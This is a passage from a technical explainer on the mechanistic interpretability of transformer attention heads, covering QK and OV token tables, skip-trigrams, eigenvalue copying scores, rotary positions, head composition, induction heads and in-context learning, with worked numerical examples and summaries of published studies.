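$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

**Score.** At the position of " is", the score for " France" is $x_2^T W_{QK} x_1 = 2$ and the score for " is" is $x_2^T W_{QK} x_2 = 0$. Dividing by $\sqrt{1}$ leaves both scores unchanged.

**Softmax.** The weights are $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$ for " France" and $0.12$ for " is".

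In the write step, $W_{OV}$ turns " France" into $(0, 0, 2)$ and " is" into $(0, 0, -1)$. The head adds the weighted sum $0.88 \cdot (0,0,2) + 0.12 \cdot (0,0,-1) \approx (0, 0, 1.64)$, so the vector at " is" becomes $(0, 1, 1.64)$.

The third entry was empty before and now holds information about " France" that a later layer or the unembedding can read. Doubling $W_K$ raises the score of " France" to 4, its weight to 0.98, and the output to $(0, 0, 1.95)$. This changes only how the two tokens' vectors are mixed, not the vectors themselves. If we instead reverse the sign of $W_V$, the weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12 but the output becomes $(0, 0, -1.64)$.

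### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

A model with no layers would embed the current token and immediately unembed it, so its logits would be $W_U W_E t$, where $t$ is the token's one-hot vector. It can only learn bigram statistics, that is, how often each token follows each other token. Adding one attention layer and expanding the product gives

$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_U W_E\, t_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_{\text{heads } h}\; \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \underbrace{(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)}_{\text{OV table}}\, t_j$$

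The weights $A^h_{ij}$ come from the scores $t_i^T (W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E)\, t_j$. With 12 heads, the logits are a sum of 13 terms, one for each path from input tokens to output. The direct path still depends only on the current token. Because the heads account for some of the bigram statistics, the direct path no longer has to match them exactly. Elhage and colleagues found that it often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

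The formula leaves out position and the scaling factor of the final layer normalisation. It can account for the normalisation before the attention layer, because in a one-layer model one can apply that normalisation once to each column of $W_E$.

All the matrices in the sum now have tokens on both sides, so a person can read their entries:

| Matrix | Row | Column | Meaning of an entry | Maximum rank |
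|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_U W_E$ | Next token | Current token | Change in the next token's logit | 768 |
| $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ | Current token | Earlier token | Attention score before scaling | 64 |
| $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | Next token | Earlier token | Change in the next token's logit, per unit of attention | 64 |

*Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), which tries to measure how much knowledge an attention layer can hold, starts from the same three matrices and the same limits on their rank. Because of these limits, the model cannot set each entry of an OV table separately. A table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, but it is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, which together have 6.4 million.

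In a very small model, the tables can explain nearly everything. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used them to prove performance bounds for a one-layer model with a single head and number tokens. The QK table gave higher scores to larger numbers, whatever the current token was. In the OV table of the main model, every number above 5 raised its own logit more than any other number's. The exceptions were the smallest numbers, which are rarely the largest in a sequence. By attending to large numbers and copying them, the head pushes the output towards the largest number in the sequence.

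### Skip-trigrams and an error they predict

Elhage and colleagues use the term skip-trigram for a pattern of the form "A … B C". When the current token is B and A occurred somewhere earlier, the attention head raises the probability that C comes next. A head produces this pattern when its QK table has a large entry connecting B to A and its OV table has a large entry connecting A to C.

In the one-layer models studied in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", most heads used much of their capacity for copying. They did this through skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely to come next. In copying, C is the same as A or similar to it. The OV table makes a token raise its own logit, and the QK table restricts this to places where the token would plausibly fit. Some of the copying depends on how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" is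 a single token after a space, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". At an "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". Other skip-trigrams store associations. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text, "nes" becomes more likely after "K", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

The tables also predict a specific mistake. The effect of a skip-trigram is a product of two factors, roughly

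$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

where $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the next one. No factor depends on $b$ and $c$ together. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At " in", it puts a weight of 0.5 on "keep", and at " at", a weight of 0.4. Its OV table has 4 for "keep" to " mind" and 3 for "keep" to " bay". These numbers are invented, but any positive ones give the same pattern:

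| Current token | Weight on "keep" | Added to logit of " mind" | Added to logit of " bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " in" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| " at" | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Softmax weights are never negative, so the sign of each change comes from the OV table, which does not depend on the current token. Two heads could avoid the error by handling one phrase each. The direct path could also lower " bay" after " in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" appeared.

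Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently in the expanded tables, although they say their printed examples were slightly cherry-picked. They did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance, or whether they also occur in larger models, where other components might partly mask them. A wrong prepositional phrase is a minor error, but in this case an analyst can find its cause in the weights before running the model on any text.

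### Eigenvalues and copying

The OV table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has billions of entries, and searching it for large ones gives examples without showing what a head mostly does. To check for copying, Elhage and colleagues summarise the table by its eigenvalues. If $Mv = \lambda v$ with a positive $\lambda$, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of those same tokens. In practice, $v$ usually has both positive and negative entries, for example positive for singular words and negative for plural ones. Attending to a singular word then makes singular words more likely and plural words less likely.

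A common summary divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their sizes:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The result is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and near 0 for a random matrix, whose eigenvalues spread evenly around zero and are often complex. Computing it takes little compute even though $M$ is large. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so it is enough to use the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$.

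By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model were significantly copying, which matched what they found by inspecting the tables by hand. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applied the same formula to a one-layer model with two heads, trained to supply the right name. One head had the spectrum of a copying head. In the other head, half the eigenvalues were real and positive, and half were complex with negative real parts.

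The summary can mislead because it describes copying only on average. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the summary gives a perfect score of 1. Yet attending to token 1 lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonal of the table, which gives each token's effect on itself, and how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures agreed with the eigenvalue score, but none of them captures every case. In somewhat larger models, heads often copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in a meaningful sense even though no particular token is repeated.

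*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting hallucinations, estimates the proportion of positive eigenvalues from the trace, the sum of the diagonal, because finding the eigenvalues of large matrices takes a lot of computation. The 64 × 64 shortcut avoids much of this computation. The trace also gives a cruder estimate of the proportion than the eigenvalues themselves, since it equals their sum, so one large positive eigenvalue can outweigh many small negative ones.

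For QK matrices, the architecture itself can fix the count of positive and negative eigenvalues. A researcher named Migliarini had examined one head of GPT-2, using the symmetric part of its QK matrix, $\tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^T)$. Of the 64 largest eigenvalues, 33 were negative, and Migliarini suggested that they caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, then checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every one. The reason is an identity for the score of a vector with itself:

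$$q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert q + k \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert q - k \rVert^2$$

If the 128 query and key coordinates are independent functions of the input, the dot product of an input's query with its own key is a sum of 64 positive squares and 64 negative ones. The numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues therefore don't depend on what the head has learned, although the sizes of the eigenvalues might. The eigenvalues of an OV table don't have to split evenly between positive and negative.

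A head that clearly copies might not cause the behaviour under study in the way its output suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a phase of training when models do worse than chance because they favour a repeated name. One head, L5H9, attended to the repeated name and wrote in that name's direction. But when the researchers removed a direction from which they could decode that a name was repeated, performance in the worst phase fell further instead of recovering. They base their causal claim about copying on experiments that replaced head outputs and changed the identity of the source token, and treat spectrum-like measures as supporting evidence.

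### Competition between tokens

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as ensembles of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read from the model's weights. A critic on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, objected that this is false as a mathematical claim, because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. When a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others, so a token's effect depends on the other tokens in the text.

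The counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model gets the first three letters and has to predict the last, which is T if the first two are AC or BD, and F if they are AD or BC.

No sum of skip-trigrams can do this. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts that the letters A, B, C and D add to the logit of T minus the logit of F when the current token is Q, and let $k$ be the contribution of Q itself. The four strings require

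$$a + c + k > 0, \quad b + d + k > 0, \quad a + d + k < 0, \quad b + c + k < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a + b + c + d + 2k > 0$, but adding the last two gives $a + b + c + d + 2k < 0$, so the inequalities cannot all hold.

A single attention layer with two heads solves the task. The table gives each head's attention scores from Q and what it writes for each letter:

| Letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
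|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | – | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | – |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | – | −100,000 | – |

For the string ACQ, head 1 gives A and Q scores of −100,000 and C a score of 0, so practically all its attention goes to C, and it writes T. Head 2 attends to A and writes nothing. The model correctly predicts T. For ADQ, head 1 attends to D and writes F, while head 2 again attends to A and writes nothing. For BCQ, head 1 attends to B and writes nothing, and head 2 attends to C and writes F. For BDQ, head 2 attends to D and writes T. The huge scores are only for clarity. With scores of 10 and −10 instead, the chosen letter would still receive more than 99.9% of the attention.

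In head 1, the skip-trigram "C … Q T" has its full effect after A and almost none after B. The entry for C in the QK table is 0 in both cases, so an analyst could not tell them apart from that entry alone. The critic suggests that a head in a real model might respond to nouns in news articles by suggesting related nouns, but switch off in computer code by attending strongly to programming keywords and writing nothing. The head's list of skip-trigrams would not show that it switches off in code.

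Competition between tokens for attention also affects how much a repeated word adds. Suppose a head has a default token with score 0, and one copy of some word with score −3. The word gets about 5% of the attention, and adding a second copy raises the combined share to about 9%. If the word's score were 10, a single copy would already take practically all of the attention, so a second would add almost nothing.

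Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he thinks of this behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins binding to one another, where a protein that binds more strongly can block another, but the binding strengths are still the right thing to measure. He agreed that the example was clarifying, and said he knew that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised this could lead to such behaviour. He said that "independent" in the paper described the heads, which do add up independently, not the skip-trigrams within a head.

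The reply and the objection agree on the mathematics. The sum over paths is still exact because it includes the softmax. The OV table still gives the correct effect of each token for a given amount of attention, so the argument about "keep … in bay" also holds. Whatever competes with "keep", the ratio between the amounts by which the head raises the two endings stays the same. However, the tables can't be read as a list of rules with fixed strengths. A QK entry has meaning only relative to other entries in its row, and only for tokens that occur together in actual texts. Adding a constant to a whole row changes no attention weight.

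It is less clear how much this matters in trained models. The critic reports an informal test in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a language model "somewhat but not excellently". A commenter on *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* speculates that the skip-trigram view misled Anthropic researchers in 2023, when they believed that a toy task needed several heads sharing skip-trigrams. The critics of that work say that one copying head and one head that does the opposite can solve the task perfectly.

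The critic also sees the example as a reason to doubt that anyone can understand a model without reference to the texts it processes. Olah accepts that an analyst needs those texts to tell a useful skip-trigram from a faulty one, since the weights implement both in the same way, but he worries more about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of texts. He had once studied how a language model does arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and found an interesting partial explanation. It failed when he looked at the full training data, where the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things.

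### Rotary positions and shared keys

Position has to be treated separately because the token tables contain no information about it. In Elhage and colleagues' models, a position vector $p$ is added to the input of the queries and keys, but not to the residual stream. The score becomes $(x_i + p_i)^T W_{QK} (x_j + p_j)$, which expands into one term for the two tokens and three terms that involve positions. The token term is the same at every distance. O'Desky shows that this also holds for ALiBi, a scheme that keeps $W_{QK}$ unchanged and subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from the score.

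It does not hold for rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which, according to *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), have become the default in many models, including the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out, pair $f$ of a head with dimension $d$ turns by $\theta_f = 10{,}000^{-2f/d}$ radians per token. If $R_i$ is the combined rotation at position $i$, then $R_i^T R_j = R_{j-i}$, and the score is

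$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

Only the distance between the tokens matters, but each distance now has its own QK matrix, and therefore its own token table. A skip-trigram such as "keep … in mind" can score high when the words are close together and low when they are far apart.

For $d = 64$, the fastest pair turns 1 radian per token. If its query and key match perfectly at distance 0, its score falls to 54% of that value at distance 1 and to −99% at distance 3. The slowest pair turns only 0.00013 radians per token and keeps 99% of its score at a distance of 1,000. This fits the report in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* that Gemma-7B uses the fast pairs for heads that attend to particular positions and the slow pairs for information about meaning.

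The rotation changes how analysts have to read QK matrices. Li compared heads that attend to the previous token in seven models, measuring what share of each QK matrix's eigenvalues was imaginary, a sign of rotation. In the three RoPE models, the five strongest such heads had median percentiles of 79 to 89 on this measure among all heads in their model. In the four models with absolute positions or ALiBi, the medians were 14 to 26. Li attributes this difference to how heads find the previous token. A head with absolute positions can match neighbouring position vectors, much as it would match words, whereas a RoPE head has to use rotation. The sample is small and includes only one ALiBi model. Li also trained small models under constraints on these properties. They still learned the task, though more slowly, so the spectrum indicates the usual solution but not the only possible one.

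Analysts who want a single QK matrix can move the rotation into the residual vectors. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) transforms each residual vector so that the ordinary $W_Q$ or $W_K$ produces the rotated query or key. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is then the same at every distance between tokens, but the vectors it multiplies depend on position.

Many current models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads with separate queries share one set of keys and values. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) uses one index for query heads and another for the smaller number of key heads, and RoPE still applies to both. The derivation of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ still works if each query head gets a copy of its group's $W_K$ and $W_V$, as Li did for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B. Heads in the same group read the same information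 from each token, but they can differ in where they attend and where they write it. An intervention on the shared $W_V$ affects all of them.

RoPE on its own leaves the OV circuit unchanged, so a head writes the same vector for a token at any distance, scaled by the attention weight. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, describe an exception in DeepSeek-V4, whose keys and values share one compressed representation. The rotation meant for the keys also reaches the values, and the model has to apply an inverse rotation to the head's result. The head's output becomes

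$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O R_{j-i} W_V\, x_j$$

In such a model, the distance affects what a head writes as well as where it attends, so a single matrix $W_{OV}$ no longer describes what the head writes. García-Castellanos and colleagues added the same rotation to GPT-2-style models that do not share keys and values. In the larger model, which has 354 million parameters, the score on a set of few-shot tasks rose from 0.166 to 0.186.

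## How attention heads combine across layers

A head in a one-layer model reads token embeddings, so what it writes depends directly on the tokens it attends to. A head in the second layer reads vectors that the first layer has changed. If it attends to the wrong token, the cause may be an earlier head that wrote something misleading, either at that token or at the current position. Finding such causes means expanding the model's formula by one more layer.

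### Two layers as a sum of paths

Let $e_j = W_E t_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$. After the first layer of an attention-only model, the stream at position $i$ holds

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_{h_1} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h_1}_{ij} W_{OV}^{h_1} e_j$$

The second-layer heads read these vectors. Substituting them into the formula for the second layer, and leaving out normalisation, gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U e_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j} A^{h}_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h} e_j + \sum_{h_1, h_2} \sum_{j} (A^{h_2} A^{h_1})_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} e_j$$

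With 12 heads in each layer, this sum has 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through a pair of heads. The direct and single-head paths have the same form as those in a one-layer model.

The attention weights $A^{h_2}$ are a different matter, because the scores behind them also depend on the first layer. Take a single first-layer head, and let $y_i$ be the vector it writes at position $i$. A second-layer head's score between positions $i$ and $k$ is then

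$$(e_i + y_i)^T W_{QK} (e_k + y_k) = e_i^T W_{QK} e_k + y_i^T W_{QK} e_k + e_i^T W_{QK}\, y_k + y_i^T W_{QK}\, y_k$$

The first term is the token table. In the second, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, which is called query composition (Q-composition). In the third, it enters the key, which is called key composition (K-composition). The last term combines both. In value composition (V-composition), the later head's $W_V$ reads the earlier head's output, which produces the paths through pairs of heads in the logits.

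Elhage and colleagues measure each kind by the size of a matrix product:

| Composition | What the earlier head affects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Where the later head attends, through the current position | $\dfrac{\lVert (W_{QK}^{h_2})^T W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$ |
| Key | Where the later head attends, through the positions it could attend to | $\dfrac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$ |
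| Value | What the later head moves | $\dfrac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$ |

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices stops a head from scoring high just because its weights are large.

Even unrelated heads score above zero, because random directions in a 768-dimensional space overlap a little. For two randomly oriented matrices, the expected squared score is $1/768$, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. If both matrices instead act with equal strength on 64 directions, and the later one reads exactly the directions the earlier one writes, the score is still only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. A raw score of 0.036 could therefore look like a weak connection when there is none, so Elhage and colleagues subtract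 the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

### Virtual heads

Each path through a pair of heads has the same form as a path through one head, with attention weights $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If one head finds the subject of a clause and the other finds the previous clause, the pair can find the subject of the previous clause. Query and key composition can't produce a virtual head because they act inside the softmax.

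A model has far more virtual heads than ordinary ones. One with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads, but 9,504 pairs and 380,160 triples of heads in different layers that could form virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues speculate that large models use virtual heads for jobs too small to justify a whole 64-dimensional head, such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense.

To find out whether virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model, they had to remove terms that exist only in the expanded formula. They did this by running the model several times on the same text:

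1. The first run records all attention weights, and every later run reuses them.
2. The second run saves each head's output but adds zeros to the stream instead. Its loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) is that of the direct path alone.
3. The third run adds the outputs saved in the second run, which the heads computed from bare embeddings. This brings in the single-head paths. The run also saves a new set of outputs.
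4. The fourth run adds this new set, which brings in the virtual heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of each group of paths. Virtual heads had a small effect in this model, and among the single-head paths, those through the second layer were the most important to study. Because the attention weights stay fixed, the test does not measure query or key composition. Second-layer heads may depend on the first layer for where they attend, and some in this model did.

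### An induction head, position by position

The second-layer heads with strong key composition turned out to be induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Suppose the text so far is "When Marie Curie spoke, Marie". The table shows an idealised stream after the first layer, in which one subspace holds the token itself and another holds the token before it:

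| Position | Token | Own-token subspace | Previous-token subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "When" | "When" | "When" |
| 2 | " Marie" | " Marie" | "When" |
| 3 | " Curie" | " Curie" | " Marie" |
| 4 | " spoke" | " spoke" | " Curie" |
| 5 | "," | "," | " spoke" |
| 6 | " Marie" | " Marie" | "," |

A first-layer head fills the last column by attending one position back and copying that token into the previous-token subspace. Position 1 has nothing before it, so the head attends to "When" itself. The stream at " Curie" now also records that " Marie" came before.

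The induction head's $W_K$ reads only the previous-token subspace, so the key at position 3 represents " Marie". At position 6, its $W_Q$ reads the own-token subspace, so the query also represents " Marie". Only the key at position 3 matches this query. If a match scores 10 and every other position scores 0, position 3 gets 99.98% of the attention. The OV circuit then reads " Curie" from the own-token subspace at position 3 and raises its logit.

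At the first " Marie", no key matches. In such cases the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

The match comes from the key-composition term $e_6^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_2$, which compares the two occurrences of " Marie" at positions 6 and 2. A plot of the induction head's attention shows only a link from position 6 to position 3. It doesn't show the previous-token head or the token at position 2 that determined where the induction head attended.

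If this account is right, the table $W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$ should match tokens with themselves and the table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. For every induction head in the model, both tables were at the positive extreme. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their large composition scores, but a large norm doesn't determine the signs of the eigenvalues, so the result isn't circular. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where the learned statistics that guide copying in one-layer models don't help.

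*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports evidence in GPT-2 of another way to build an induction head. An earlier head attends from the second " Marie" to the first and copies the first one's position, 2, into the residual stream. The induction head uses this position in its query, shifts it forward by one, and attends to position 3. This method uses query composition and works only if the residual stream contains position vectors, which models with rotary embeddings don't add to it.

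### The bug in the composition scores

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that their two-layer model had no significant query or value composition, and had key composition with only one first-layer head. Olah acknowledged that a bug in his code for computing Frobenius norms had led the team to misunderstand the model's induction heads.

The code was meant to save time on low-rank matrices by replacing $AB$ with $BA$ when computing the Frobenius norm. This swap preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, if $A$ is the column $(1, 0)^T$ and $B$ is the row $(0, 1)$, then $AB$ is a 2 × 2 matrix with norm 1, but $BA$ is the number 0.

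For key composition, the code should have computed the norm of $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head. Instead, it computed the norm of a reordered product, such as $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$. That norm measures how much the later head builds its query from the same subspace that the earlier head moves into the later head's key. Induction heads do this, so they stood out, while other kinds of composition nearly disappeared from the results.

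The bug affected a single diagram. In the corrected version, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they can match on more than one preceding token. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that this model has only one composing head in the first layer or that its induction heads are of the simplest kind. The bug does not affect the path expansion, which is plain algebra and doesn't depend on the scores; the eigenvalue test, which used an identity that is valid for eigenvalues; or the test of virtual heads, which measured losses.

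### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they can use what came before. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In 2022, they studied 34 transformers during training and argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit.

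In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. Measured as the average drop in loss from position 50 to position 500, it was below 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) before the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached roughly 0.4 nats after 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

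The change also brought a new kind of error. In the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, models were worse at predicting "Potter" because they predicted the start of "Dursley" instead. The head copies correctly here, but the prediction is wrong because the text does not repeat itself.

Two things that appear together might share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

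$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This change lets a head use information from the previous token without relying on another layer. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

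Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and for some large models they had only 15 snapshots from training. In models with MLP layers, in-context learning can also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, so the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret. Their main alternative explanation was that many kinds of composition form at the same time, and that in large models the other kinds matter more than induction heads.

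Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching word in another language when the model translated a sentence. Another attended to earlier lines of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, and placed about 65% of its attention on correct positions. These examples make a broader role for such heads plausible, but don't show how much of the model's in-context learning they account for.

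### Few-shot tasks

"In-context learning" more commonly means doing a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) got a different result for this kind of learning in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is an activation that encodes a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and can make a model perform that task without examples.

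To find the heads that carry function vectors, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The top 2% of function-vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the two properties were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

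Some heads rank highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so removing the top heads of one type can also remove top heads of the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell by more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell only about as much as it did with random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

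The result reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap between early and late losses. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with size. The two papers used different measures, so they disagree less than their claims suggest. However, Yin and Steinhardt found no clear effect of either type on the loss gap in their smallest models, whereas Olsson and colleagues found a strong effect in small models. The two studies used different models, and Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads that ranked high on both properties.

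In the seven Pythia models, a family with public training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They note that this doesn't explain function-vector heads that never showed induction, and they propose testing the idea by training models without induction heads. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so induction may matter early in training even if large models later rely on it much less.

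### Finding connections in the weights of larger models

Composition scores would be most useful in models that nobody has analysed yet, but they work poorly there. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested them on GPT-2 small, using a task for which earlier work had established which heads interact. The model completes "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with " Mary". A mover head, 9.9, copies a name to the output, and inhibition heads steer its attention away from "John". The scores for these known pairs were not reliably higher than those for random pairs.

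The trouble is that the score averages over everything a head writes. The singular value decomposition splits a head's OV matrix into 64 rank-one components with singular values $\sigma_k$. If $s_k$ is the score of component $k$ with a later head, the score of the whole head satisfies

$$s^2 = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, s_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Suppose all $\sigma_k$ are equal, 63 components score 0.03, and one scores 0.3. The whole head then scores 0.048, so the one strong connection is easy to miss.

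Merullo and colleagues therefore scored the components separately. Component 2 of inhibition head 8.6 had a score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, was connected to the inhibition heads through just two components. To test these channels, the researchers deleted single components from the weights. Deleting an inhibition head's top component generally reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, though head 7.3 was an exception. When they replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of one component's output direction, the mover head avoided either the first or the second name, depending on the multiple. This happened whichever names the prompt contained, so the channel carries a position in a list.

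Merullo and colleagues studied an error that GPT-2 small makes on a "laundry list" task. The prompt lists several objects, then lists all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. The model gets worse as the list grows, and tends to pick the last object. The researchers varied the strength of three inhibition components together and recorded which object the mover head attended to. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional space, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and started to break up. Setting the components to a point in the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects, and to about 51% for eight, which is roughly the model's normal accuracy for four. The researchers had to know the right answer's place in the list to choose the point, so the method helps diagnose the error but doesn't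 yet fix it. The result suggests that the model often has the right object available but fails to select it.

The method missed one important case, the connection between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, where no component stood out. A likely reason is that a previous-token head needs many directions to convey which of 50,000 tokens came before, whereas an inhibition signal needs only one to encode "first" or "second".

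A measure from January 2026 is better suited to such broad connections. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that large singular values dominate the composition score. They ignore the singular values and compare only the subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the earlier head writes to, and let $U'$ do the same for the subspace that the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ reads from. The projection kernel is

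$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^T U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

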